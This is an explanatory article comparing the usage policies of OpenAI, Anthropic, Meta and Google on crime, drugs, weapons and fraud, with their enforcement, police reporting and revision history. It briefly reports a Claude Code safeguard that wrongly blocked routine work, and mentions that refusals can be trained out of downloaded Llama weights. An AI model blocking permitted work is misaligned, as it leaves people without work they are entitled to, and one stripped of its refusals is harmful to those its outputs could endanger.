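# AI developers' usage policies on illegal activity: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google

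## What a usage policy is and how it is enforced

Companies that develop large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, publish rules on what people may do with them. These rules are generally called usage policies, though their titles vary. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has its Usage Policies, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has its Usage Policy. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy covers its Gemini chatbot among other products, and Meta issues an Acceptable Use Policy with its Llama models. All four companies forbid criminal uses of their models, along with many legal ones.

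A company's options for responding to a violation depend largely on where the model runs. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rely on hosted models. The developer, or a cloud company working with it, controls the servers and so can monitor use and cut it off. Llama is an open-weight model, which means people can download its trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model, and run it on their own machines.

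### A contract term

A usage policy has legal force because the user has agreed to it, usually by opening an account or signing a contract that refers to it. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, for example, make the usage policies part of the agreement with each business customer. Anthropic's terms for sales through the reseller Carahsoft make compliance with its policy a condition of use. Breaking the policy is therefore a breach of contract, and the company usually responds by withdrawing the service.

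The companies set these rules themselves, without a legislature's approval, and revise them often. OpenAI's current text took effect on 20 November 2026 and Anthropic's on 12 November. The rules go further than criminal law. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibits real-money gambling and political campaigning, both lawful in many countries, and academic dishonesty, which schools mostly handle. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits erotic chats and "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models".

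A company also needs far less evidence to act against a user than a criminal court needs to convict one. Anthropic reserves the right to act if it suspects that a user may have violated the policy, and OpenAI may withhold access if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Some bans have nothing to do with what the user asked the model. For example, Anthropic's help page *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists among the grounds for a ban opening an account from a country where the company does not offer its service. Bans, including the totals that companies publish, are therefore weak evidence of crime.

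Almost every crime committed with Claude also breaches Anthropic's policy, because the policy forbids any violation of the laws that apply where the user is. But obeying the policy does not give anyone a legal defence. OpenAI tells users that its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements".

The parties to a contract can agree on different terms, unlike people subject to a criminal statute. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) confirms that express permissions in a customer's existing agreement continue to apply, and both OpenAI and Anthropic grant exceptions to particular customers.

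### Law, policy, refusal and safeguard

A question that a chatbot refuses to answer is often neither illegal nor against the company's rules. Criminal law applies to people, and courts decide whether someone broke it. A usage policy is the company's written rules for users, and company staff or automated systems decide whether a user broke them. A refusal is when the model declines a request because of its training. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post on violence, describes training ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable an attack, while still discussing violence for historical or educational reasons. OpenAI concedes that the line between the two can be subtle, so a model may refuse requests that the policy permits or answer ones that it prohibits.

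Real-time safeguards are automated systems that block or limit a model's output while someone is using it. They can restrict people who have done nothing wrong. For example, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's announcement on 30 October that ChatGPT will give users believed to be under 18 less practical detail about weapons, even where nothing suggests violent intent.

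A harmless fault from June 2026 shows that safeguards can block activity that both the law and the usage policy allow. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rejected ordinary work with a notice of a "Usage Policy violation". *Claude Code keeps blocking you with a "Usage Policy violation"*, a guide by yurukusa based on user reports, describes a block that routine database edits triggered and that then persisted through the whole session, so that even typing "hi" set it off. Rewording the message did not help, because the wording had not caused the block. The notice was wrong, and Anthropic's current policy states that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation".

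A model may also fail to detect a use that breaks the policy. A student who has a chatbot write an essay and hands it in as their own breaks OpenAI's rule on academic dishonesty, but the request may look like any other request for an essay.

### From approval in advance to monitoring

OpenAI at first vetted products before the public could use them. In 2021 its customers were mainly software developers, who built applications on its GPT-3 model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. *Going Live with OpenAI-Powered Apps*, a chapter in a Packt handbook for these developers, says they had to submit a pre-launch form and get OpenAI's approval before releasing an application. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or, in some cases, a "turndown".

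The changelog at the foot of OpenAI's usage policies indicates how detailed this vetting was. In February 2021 the company clarified that it did not permit tweet and Instagram post generators. In March it added detailed case-by-case requirements, and in November it revised its lists of disallowed uses and uses it would almost always approve.

OpenAI ended this system in two steps in the autumn of 2022. On 25 October it stopped making developers wait for approval. According to its registration form, they could launch as soon as they had submitted it, provided that the application followed the rules and passed along an identifier for each end user. On 9 November the company dropped registration altogether and announced that it would look for violations by "a combination of automated and manual methods". According to a thread on its developer forum, *We no longer require you to register your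 applications with OpenAI*, the company said the change would prevent misuse more effectively and reduce "up-front friction for developers".

Advance review could stop a bad product before it reached anyone, but OpenAI was judging only the developer's description of the product, and users of an approved application might then type anything. Monitoring covers what people actually type, but OpenAI can act only afterward. Three weeks after the change, OpenAI released ChatGPT, whose users write to the model directly, so there is no outside developer's application to review.

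### How enforcement works on a hosted model

Enforcement now usually starts with software. OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026), the Italian edition of its page on content moderation, lists classifiers (models trained to sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching. Hash-matching turns an image or video into a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known files, as Google explains in its account of how it finds child abuse material. This method can only find files that somebody has already identified, so Google uses AI to look for new ones. OpenAI also acts on reports from users and outsiders. For its generative AI products, Google looks for attempts to produce content for illegal activities and to bypass its safety protections, among other things.

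Anthropic applies its violation thresholds to an API customer's entire account, so a firm that passes on requests from thousands of its own users may get a warning for what a few of them did.

A person then reviews the case, at least some of the time. OpenAI writes in its post on violence that trained staff assess flagged accounts in the context of the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because software can detect a worrying signal without capturing intent. The reviewers may dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer examination. On its moderation page, which covers every kind of violation, OpenAI says only that its team "may review flagged content", so a user who is warned or banned for something other than violence cannot assume that a person looked at the case first.

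Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) states that human reviewers read a subset of chats, partly to deal with violations of the company's prohibited use policy, and that Google keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years. If users turn off the setting that saves their activity, Google still holds their chats for 72 hours and may use them, with help from human reviewers, to protect the company, its users and the public.

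If the company finds a violation, it can respond with anything from a warning to a permanent ban. OpenAI weighs the severity of the violation, the user's record and any legal requirements. If an offence merits a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately, and it may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop the person from opening new ones. Anthropic may warn users, slow down or limit their access, suspend them or terminate their accounts. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), it also takes these actions for breaches of several documents besides the usage policy, including its terms of service and its list of supported regions.

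Google describes a more gradual approach. It notifies users once it has confirmed a violation, and it may impose restrictions after repeated violations. These can apply to the user's whole Google account as well as the chatbot, and for many people that account includes their email and photographs.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all accept appeals, and each company decides appeals against its own penalties. OpenAI provides an appeal form and reverses the action if the appeal succeeds, but it says only that it "may" tell users why it acted. Banned Claude users can find the appeal form by logging in to the closed account, and can usually export their data from the same screen. Google includes an appeal link in the restriction notice, and in child abuse cases it will review an appeal at most twice.

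### When a company contacts the authorities

Most cases involve only the company and the user, and OpenAI says this is true even of bans for violence. The clearest exception is child sexual abuse. OpenAI reports apparent abuse material and related conduct to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house that passes such reports to police. Google reports to NCMEC or to equivalent bodies elsewhere, and its reports may include the material itself and information that identifies the user. Anthropic reports the material, any activity that helps to produce or spread it, and situations in which a child may be at imminent risk. US law requires online providers to report apparent abuse material once they know of it.

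OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The user need not have named a target, a method and a time. The company adopted this looser test recently. O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that in June 2025 OpenAI had banned the person who later carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but had not told the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". Under the newer criteria, it would have referred the account to them.

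When a government asks for a user's data, Anthropic requires valid legal process, such as a warrant, unless it believes an emergency may result in imminent physical harm or death. Separate terms cover information that Anthropic volunteers. *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), a critical post on the forum LessWrong, reports that since 8 July 2026 the company may share personal data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to comply with the law, to prevent serious harm to people or property, to address fraud or other illegal activity, or to enforce its terms and protect rights and safety. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* already allowed any disclosure that the company judged necessary to protect someone's health and safety, so the change is smaller than the post's alarmed account suggests.

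These clauses set out what Anthropic may do, but not when it will do it. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, reports that the company used this power in a Florida case, which went from an automated flag to a human reviewer to the local police. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, objects that the company has not published a threshold for such a decision or said who makes it or how quickly. Google's enforcement page for generative AI is even less detailed and does not mention the police.

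*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal site, argues that the law should require providers to report serious threats rather than leave the choice to them. It addresses OpenAI's objection that police may turn up at the homes of people who have broken no law, and adds that a startled person may react in a way that leads to serious harm. It proposes that experts screen the reports first, which would reduce the risk but not remove it.

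### Llama and the limits of a licence

Very few of these enforcement methods work on a copy of Llama that runs on someone's own computer. Meta instead applies its policy through the model's licence. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, as under its *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, anyone who accesses or uses the model agrees to the rules by doing so. The licence also makes those rules part of its terms. If a user breaks them, Meta may end the licence, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. If the user carries on, Meta can sue for breach of contract and perhaps for copyright infringement, although it remains unsettled whether copyright protects a model's parameters.

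Meta has to learn of a violation before it can act on it. Users' prompts never pass through its servers, so it has nothing to scan or review, and it asks people who know of a violation to report it by email. It has no account to suspend and cannot check whether a former licensee has deleted the files. The model's refusals also offer less protection, because a person who holds the parameters can retrain the model to stop refusing. Meta forbids users to remove safety measures, but breaches of this rule are as hard for it to detect as any others.

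The duty to report child abuse also shifts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report it themselves, whereas Meta includes "failure to report Child Sexual Abuse Material" in its list of prohibited conduct for Llama users. If a cloud company runs Llama on its own servers for paying customers, that company can monitor use and cut customers off much as OpenAI can, but Meta still cannot.

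## What the current rules say about crime, drugs, weapons and fraud

The four companies word their policies differently enough that the same lawful request can breach one and comply with another. OpenAI's policy that took effect on 20 November 2026 kept the lines on weapons and illicit goods from the October 2025 version. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from 17 December 2024 and was still current in August 2026. The Meta rules covered here are those for Llama 4. Separate terms cover Meta's newer Muse models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announces a Muse Model License for that model, and Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* lists the Apache 2.0 licence for a smaller one. The contract terms that ConductAtlas tracks apply another acceptable use policy to models that Meta hosts.

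The table gives each company's most direct wording on the four subjects.

| | Crime in general | Drugs | Weapons | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "illicit activities, goods, or services" | No separate rule | "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" | "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" |
| Anthropic | "Violate any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction" | "Illegally produce, acquire, sell, or distribute controlled or regulated substances" | "Develop, produce, modify, design, or test weapons"; "Illegally acquire, sell, or transfer weapons" | "fraudulent activities, schemes, scams, extortion, phishing", in a list of nine items |
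| Meta (Llama 4) | "Any other criminal activity" | "Illegal drugs and regulated/controlled substances" | "Guns and illegal weapons (including weapon development)" | "Generating, promoting, or furthering fraud"; "fake reviews" |
| Google | "illegal activities or violations of law" | "instructions for synthesising or accessing illegal or regulated substances" | No separate rule | "Frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions"; "Spam, phishing, or malware" |

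### Crime and drugs

OpenAI's usage policy covers both crime in general and drugs with the phrase "illicit activities, goods, or services". It does not define "illicit" or name any drug. OpenAI's separate rules for merchants, the *Commerce policies*, are more specific. They prohibit "illegal or regulated drugs, including cannabis/THC products", along with drug paraphernalia, prescription-only medicines and weight-loss supplements. Those rules limit what merchants may sell, so they are only limited evidence of what OpenAI means by illicit goods when somebody asks ChatGPT a question.

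Anthropic prohibits producing, acquiring, selling or distributing controlled substances only where this is illegal, so the rule does not cover a pharmacist ordering morphine or a patient collecting a prescription. Meta's list of prohibited activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm" includes "regulated/controlled substances" as well as illegal drugs. Read literally, this would stop a hospital from using Llama to track its morphine, which Meta probably did not intend.

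Google prohibits content that facilitates illegal activities, such as instructions for making or obtaining illegal or regulated substances. This rule covers what the model writes, whereas Anthropic's drug rule covers what the user does. Suppose a chemistry student asks out of curiosity how people make methamphetamine, but never makes any. The question does not breach Anthropic's drug rule, because the student has not illegally produced anything. Google's rule would still prohibit the model from giving instructions, whatever the student does with them. OpenAI's rule is closer to Anthropic's, since it prohibits using the service "for" illicit activities. Meta's rule covers both content and conduct, because Llama users may not "engage in, promote, generate, contribute to, encourage, plan, incite, or further" illegal activity or content.

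A company can train a model to withhold certain kinds of text, but the model cannot determine what a person will do after reading an answer. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, explains that developers often filter prohibited content out of their training data too, and notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse "direct requests for illicit advice". The chemistry student may therefore get a refusal from Claude as well. Trying to trick Claude into answering does breach Anthropic's policy, which separately prohibits bypassing the model's guardrails.

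### Weapons

Anthropic's rules are stricter on making weapons than on buying or selling them. Users may not develop, produce, modify, design or test weapons, even if they hold a manufacturer's licence. They may not acquire, sell or transfer weapons illegally, or get around licensing and export controls, but the rule does not cover lawful buying and selling. Anthropic prohibits acquiring explosive devices and biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons even where the law allows it. Its specific prohibitions include arming drones, writing targeting software and altering a biological agent so that it spreads more easily or resists treatment.

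OpenAI prohibits "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). The wording doesn't limit the ban to illegal purchases, and it explicitly covers conventional weapons as well as weapons of mass destruction.

Meta's rule against "guns and illegal weapons" covers lawful guns too, because "illegal" modifies only "weapons". Meta also prohibits military uses, any use in the nuclear industry and work on materials covered by American arms-export rules.

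Google's policy does not contain the word "weapon", but it prohibits facilitating violence, terrorism and illegal activities, so using a model to plan a shooting or build an illegal machine gun would still breach it. The omission matters for people who work with weapons lawfully. For example, a licensed gunsmith who used a model to design a new hunting rifle would breach the other three policies, but apparently not Google's.

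### Fraud and some lawful conduct

OpenAI's rule on fraud is six words long, while Anthropic's section on "Fraudulent, Abusive, or Predatory Practices" lists nine items in about 160 words. Of the four companies, only Anthropic names counterfeit goods, predatory lending and forged documents, including fake IDs, currency and employment records. Anthropic and Google both name phishing, in which a scammer poses as a trusted sender to steal passwords or money. Anthropic and Meta both name fake reviews.

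Much of this detail makes little difference to what the policies prohibit. Selling a forged passport is plainly deceit, so OpenAI's six words cover it too. The longer list matters more for conduct that may be legal. Some predatory lending and aggressive debt collection is legal in some countries, and a lender that complies with the law may not consider its loans fraud. Anthropic's policy still bars that lender from using Claude for deceptive or abusive practices that exploit people because of their age, disability or economic situation.

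Some rules also cover conduct that is legal in many places. OpenAI is the only one of the four to prohibit "real money gambling", and it makes no exception for licensed operators. The phrase doesn't make clear whether the rule covers only running a casino or also asking ChatGPT which horse to bet on. OpenAI's rules for merchants are clearer because they name online casinos and sportsbooks. Anthropic prohibits facilitating prostitution, which some countries allow. A licensed business could argue that this rule does not apply to it because the rule appears under a heading about illegal activity, but the rule itself does not include the word "illegally".

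### A hunter choosing a rifle

Anthropic's weapons rule permits a licensed hunter to ask a chatbot which rifle to buy for deer, because the purchase is legal. A different rule prohibits facilitating violence against animals. Read literally, it could include hunting, but it is in a section on incitement and hatred and probably targets cruelty. The hunter may not ask how to lighten the rifle's trigger, because that is modifying a weapon, which Anthropic prohibits even where it is legal.

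OpenAI's rule appears to prohibit the original question about buying a hunting rifle, because buying the rifle is procurement and hunting with it is use. The rule's heading, "Protect people", suggests that OpenAI had attacks on people in mind, but the wording doesn't limit the rule to such attacks.

Llama's rules also seem to prohibit the question, since they cover any use "related to" guns. The hunter would have a weak defence in saying that choosing a deer rifle endangers nobody, because Meta prohibits even lawful and useful work under another item on the same list. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* describes an electric company that wants Llama's help in managing a city's power grid. Meta answers that the policy prohibits this, even with government certification, because the list includes operating critical infrastructure. By the same reasoning, a hunting licence would not help the hunter.

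Google's policy probably permits questions about how to buy a rifle with a license, because the purchase is legal. Rifles are regulated goods in most countries, and advice on buying one could count as instructions for "accessing" such goods, but the policy lists those instructions as an example of facilitating illegal activity.

### A cannabis grower and the question of whose law applies

Canadian national law lets most households grow a few cannabis plants. Anthropic's policy permits an adult there to ask how to look after them, because it prohibits only illegal production and refers to the laws "in your jurisdiction". Meta's wording prohibits the same request, because cannabis is still a regulated substance in Canada even though it is legal.

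If "illicit" in OpenAI's policy means illegal where the user lives, a Canadian may ask about cannabis. But OpenAI's rules for merchants prohibit cannabis products without mentioning local law, so the company might apply one standard everywhere.

Google's general rule applies only where some activity is illegal, which again favours the grower, although its example mentions regulated substances. A rule about content is also hard to apply because the text of a growing guide doesn't show where its reader lives. The same guide would help a Canadian stay within the law and help someone in Japan break it.

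Anthropic is the only one of the four companies to specify whose law applies. Its policy also defines a child as anyone under 18 "regardless of jurisdiction", so the company evidently sets a single worldwide standard when it wants one. This supports the view that local law decides the drug question.

Even so, "your jurisdiction" does not always make clear which law applies. Several American states let adults grow cannabis, but federal law forbids it, and residents are subject to both. Because the policy prohibits violating any applicable law, the stricter one presumably prevails, so a grower in Colorado would breach the policy while a grower in Canada would not. Anthropic also counts both the company that builds a product on Claude and the people who use that product as "users", and they may live under different laws. A firm in Texas that offered gardening advice to Canadians would have to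 consider the laws of both places.

### A sample scam message

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to write a fake message from her elderly father's bank so she can show him what a scam looks like. Her purpose counts in her favor under three of the policies. Anthropic prohibits generating content "for" fraudulent activities, and this message is meant to prevent fraud. OpenAI's rule on scams is part of a ban on using its services "to manipulate or deceive people", and Meta's is part of a ban on intentionally deceiving others, but she isn't manipulating or deceiving anyone.

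Google's position is less certain. Its policy prohibits content that "facilitates" phishing, and a convincing sample could do that if a criminal copied it. She would have a good case for Google's educational exception, but Google decides whether to grant it.

If she instead sends her father the message without warning, to see whether he falls for it, she is deceiving him, even if it is for his own good. Read literally, OpenAI's ban on "deceit" and Meta's ban on intentionally misleading others would both apply. Anthropic's ban on social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information or access, might apply too. None of these rules makes an exception for good intentions.

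A user's purpose matters more in the rules on fraud than in those on guns and drugs. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, so applying a rule against it involves considering why somebody wants the text. The rules on guns and controlled substances list objects, and an object stays on the list even when a user has a good reason for being interested in it.

### Exceptions

Google may allow otherwise prohibited material because of "educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic considerations", or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. The clause includes no procedure for requesting an exception, so a teacher or novelist cannot be sure beforehand that one will apply.

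OpenAI grants "specific partners" exceptions case by case. It considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards that apply and the partner's commitments on compliance. An approval may require a written agreement, and it covers only the named partner, use and conditions. The policy's main example is work for national security, intelligence and law enforcement agencies. Even these customers must preserve human judgment over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and follow OpenAI's principles on mass domestic surveillance.

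Anthropic has two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, which adjust its real-time safeguards but not its rules. The policy already allows authorised security research, such as looking for weaknesses in a client's network with the client's permission. The safeguards may still block this work because an attacker's requests can look identical, and verification is meant to prevent these mistaken blocks.

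In a contract with a government customer, Anthropic may "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if it judges that the contract and the safeguards adequately reduce the potential harm. The policy offers no equivalent to private companies, so an army might negotiate permission for weapons work that a licensed gun manufacturer could not get.

Meta invites researchers, academic institutions, government agencies and other organisations to email a detailed request if they want to use Llama in a way its policy prohibits. It considers each request individually. Because Meta cannot monitor downloaded copies, this option is mainly useful to organisations that want to be sure they are complying with the contract.

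These procedures are unlikely to help the hunter or the grower. OpenAI and Meta designed them for organisations with a project to describe, and an individual with one question about a rifle would probably not apply for partner status.

### The case for and against broad wording

Short, general rules are often criticized for leaving users to guess what they mean. OpenAI faced this criticism in January 2024, when it replaced a more detailed policy. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, said the company wanted principles that were "easy to remember and apply", because ordinary people around the world were now using its tools and building their own versions of ChatGPT. He described "Don't harm others" as "broad yet easily grasped". *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (Biddle, 2024) also quotes an expert who saw a "distinct difference" between the two texts, since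 the old one had clearly stated its ban on weapons development.

Google gave a similar reason for its current wording, saying in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it was simplifying the language and adding clear examples without introducing new rules. The examples help with some questions, but the one about "regulated" goods causes the doubt over the rifle and the cannabis plants.

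A broad rule covers crimes that a detailed list leaves out, an advantage neither company mentions. No list can include every crime, and readers may assume that anything missing is permitted. Anthropic and Meta, which have the longer lists, both add a general item for any other illegal activity.

The objection is still a good one, but more detail would not necessarily answer it. Meta's policy is much more detailed than OpenAI's on crime and weapons, yet it is no more helpful to the hunter or the grower. Anthropic's policy is fairly clear for both, largely because it uses the word "illegally". OpenAI's rule on buying weapons gives a hunter who reads it carefully a reason to hesitate. OpenAI could fix this by adding the same word, which would not make the rule any harder to remember.

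## How the wording has changed since 2023

Until September 2025, Anthropic prohibited marketing or distributing weapons of any kind, so a licensed gun shop could not use Claude to write an advertisement for pistols. The current rule on dealing in weapons covers only illegal deals, and the policy has no rule against such an advertisement.

Comparing old and new versions of a usage policy shows how a company changed what it told users they could not do, but it is much weaker evidence of how strictly the company applied its rules. Anthropic reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. It did not revise its policy during those later six months, so most of the rise probably came from something other than new wording, such as better detection or more users.

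The companies also don't explain in the policies why they changed them. Readers have to rely on the companies' announcements, some of which left out the changes that critics cared about most.

### OpenAI's revision of January 2024

In February 2023 OpenAI merged its separate rules on use cases and content into a single policy, built around a list of disallowed uses. The list included illegal activity, malware, fraudulent or deceptive activity, and "activity that has high risk of physical harm". Biddle, writing for the news site The Intercept, quotes "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as two of the examples OpenAI gave under the physical harm entry.

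OpenAI replaced this list on 10 January 2024. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024), a note for the tracking project Open Terms Archive, describes three new sets of prohibitions. The first, the "universal" rules, applied to everyone. The second applied to people who built products on OpenAI's models, including custom versions of ChatGPT called GPTs. The third applied to GPTs in OpenAI's online store.

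The universal rules covered crime, drugs and weapons. One required users to comply with applicable laws. According to a copy on the website WiredWhite, its examples of illegal activity included "the development or distribution of illegal substances, goods, or services". The old entry on illegal activity had covered drug dealing without naming it, so this clause made the rule more explicit but probably no wider. Another rule prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example.

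OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses. An army clerk who used ChatGPT to process purchase orders for boots would have broken the old rules, but the new list did not prohibit this as long as the work did not involve developing or using weapons, or injuring anyone.

Readers who relied on summaries could easily have missed the deletion. OpenAI wrote in its changelog that it revised the policies to be "clearer" and provide "more service-specific guidance". Bai describes the universal rules as the existing restrictions, rephrased and with examples added. This is fair for most of them but leaves out the deletion.

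### The reaction and OpenAI's reply

Biddle reported the deletion within days. One expert Biddle consulted, Heidy Khlaaf, then engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected that the new text emphasised "flexibility and compliance with the law", although much military activity and weapons development is lawful. Her criticism applies better to the military ban than to the weapons ban, because OpenAI still prohibited developing weapons, even where it was legal.

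Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought a ban worded around weapons left room for OpenAI to support other parts of a military operation, such as command and control. She thought it would be "disingenuous" to treat these as separate from the weapons they serve. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, questioned the timing, given the use of AI to select targets in Gaza. She also said the remaining language was vague and didn't make clear how OpenAI would enforce it.

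OpenAI's old wording was clearer, but it was uncertain how the company would enforce it. The Intercept reported in 2023 that OpenAI would not say whether it would apply its military ban to the Pentagon.

Felix, OpenAI's spokesperson, declined to tell Biddle whether the new rule on harm covered all military use. He did say that OpenAI's bans on making or using weapons, hurting people and damaging property applied to the military too. In a later email, he said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, citing a plan to build cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He wrote that the revision was meant to provide "clarity and the ability to have these discussions".

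That email is a much fuller explanation than the changelog entry, and it largely supports Suchman's reading. OpenAI wanted to work with the military on projects other than weapons, and its old policy was an obstacle.

### OpenAI's wording since then

OpenAI revised the universal rules again on 29 January 2025. Its one-sentence changelog entry gives the purpose as clarifying "prohibitions under applicable laws", without identifying which ones.

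The next revision, on 29 October 2025, set out one list of rules for all of OpenAI's products. By then "develop or use weapons" had become "weapons development, procurement, or use", with a mention of conventional weapons and CBRNE, and "illegal substances, goods, or services" had become "illicit activities, goods, or services". These small changes cause most of the difficulty for the hunter and the cannabis grower discussed earlier, because the January 2024 text did not mention buying a weapon and used "illegal" where the current text has the less certain "illicit".

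OpenAI's October 2025 policy also brought back a restriction on military work, prohibiting use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". In less than two years, the company had gone from a flat ban on military use to no specific rule, and then to a ban with an approval process.

The November 2026 version extends that process to law enforcement and leaves the lines on fraud, weapons and illicit goods unchanged. The section on children now names sextortion, which is blackmail that uses sexual images.

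### Anthropic on crime, drugs and fraud

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which took effect in September 2023, dealt with crime largely by restricting what Claude could write. Users could not have it "provide instructions on how to commit or facilitate any type of crime". A similar rule covered instructions for creating illegal substances or goods. The curious chemistry student discussed earlier would have breached both rules, though the student does not breach Anthropic's current drug rule.

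The change began in June 2024, when Anthropic dropped the references to instructions and prohibited engaging in or facilitating illegal activity, "such as the use, acquisition, or exchange of illegal and controlled substances". By November 2026 the drug clause began with the word "illegally", and Anthropic had removed use from it and added production. The general clause had changed from prohibiting "any illegal activity" to prohibiting violations of any other applicable law in the user's jurisdiction.

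Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now "Usage Policy")*, a summary of the 2024 rewrite, describes a policy "refined and restructured" to give more detail about whom it covers. It does not mention the new approach to crime or that Anthropic had removed its ban on using Claude to "gamble or bet on sports", an activity OpenAI now prohibits.

Anthropic has mostly added to its prohibitions on fraud. The 2023 text prohibited content for "fraudulent activities, scams, phishing, or malware". In 2024 the company added counterfeit goods, payday loans that exploit vulnerable people and abusive debt collection. It also limited the original rule to content that could cause "direct financial or psychological harm". That condition may have allowed content for scams that had little chance of working, and Anthropic had removed it by 2026. The 2026 text also names extortion and forged documents,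 and it covers carrying out a fraud as well as generating content for one.

### Anthropic on weapons and hacking

Anthropic has rewritten its main weapons clause in every major revision. The table shows how the clause opens in each version and the phrase that states when the company may act against a user. The weapons wording for 2025 comes from ConductAtlas' *Universal Prohibition on Weapons Development*.

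| Version | Weapons | When Anthropic may act |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | "Design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons" | "If we discover" |
| June 2024 | "Produce, modify, design, market, or distribute weapons" | "If we learn" |
| September 2025 | "Produce, modify, design, or illegally acquire weapons" | "If we learn" |
| November 2026 | "Develop, produce, modify, design, or test weapons"; "Illegally acquire, sell, or transfer weapons" | "If we suspect" |

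The 2025 revision added a clause on high-yield explosives and CBRN weapons. The older rule against making weapons already covered nerve agents, for example. The new clause also covered precursors, the materials used to make such weapons, and modifications that help a weapon evade detection or medical treatment.

The same revision made the policy more lenient for lawful dealers by removing "market, or distribute", so the gun shop may now advertise its pistols. *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape*, an August 2025 article in The Verge, noted that Anthropic's summary did not highlight the weapons changes. The article concentrated on the part of the revision that made the policy stricter.

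In *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic attributed its new section on hacking to rapid progress in AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and to misuse it had reported in March 2025. The 2023 policy already barred users from gaining "unauthorized access to computer systems or networks", but only in a couple of general sentences. The current section lists particular acts, such as creating ransomware and building tools to run botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

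In November 2026 Anthropic added wording that names software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" and prohibits putting weapons on drones or vehicles. Under the 2025 clause on "weaponization and delivery processes", a programmer writing the aiming software for a gun turret might have argued that code is neither a weapon nor a delivery process. The new text also includes the words "retrofitted hardware", which cover somebody who converts an ordinary product into a weapon.

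The 2026 text also states that its rules do not "categorically prohibit use by any particular industry". A rifle manufacturer may therefore use Claude to run its payroll, but not to design or produce rifles.

Between these two versions, in February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to remove restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that an appeals court upheld the designation, although a court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation.

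### From learning of a violation to suspecting one

In November 2026 Anthropic lowered its threshold for acting on violations, which affects every Claude user (right-hand column of the table). It now needs only to suspect "that you may have violated" the policy, whereas from June 2024 it had reserved the right to act if it learned "that you have violated" it.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, points out that Anthropic added two milder responses at the same time, a warning and a limit on access. The warning restored an option from the 2023 policy. A warning makes the lower threshold easier to defend, because a company can reasonably warn someone on evidence that would not justify a ban. But the policy does not restrict weaker cases to the milder responses, so Anthropic can also terminate an account on suspicion.

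If a user appeals a ban by arguing that Anthropic has not established a violation, the company can now answer that it did not have to. The new wording does not show that Anthropic bans people on weaker evidence than before. Automated systems estimate how likely a violation is, and the company may have been acting on such estimates all along while describing them as knowledge.

Anthropic also stopped treating a blocked answer as a sign of wrongdoing. The 2025 policy, as Rijo quotes it, had said the company might block outputs "when inputs violate our Usage Policy".

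### Google's claim that nothing changed

Google has revised its policy once, in December 2024. The company said in its announcement that the update did not "introduce any new policies, nor change how we enforce them". The claim about enforcement cannot be checked from the policy texts, but the claim that there were no new policies is not quite right.

Google's March 2023 policy prohibited instructions for making or accessing "illegal substances, goods, or services". The 2024 version changed this to "illegal or regulated substances, goods, or services". Adding "or regulated" created the doubt, discussed earlier, about whether the policy allows lawful requests about rifles and cannabis, though Google may have seen the change as a clarification.

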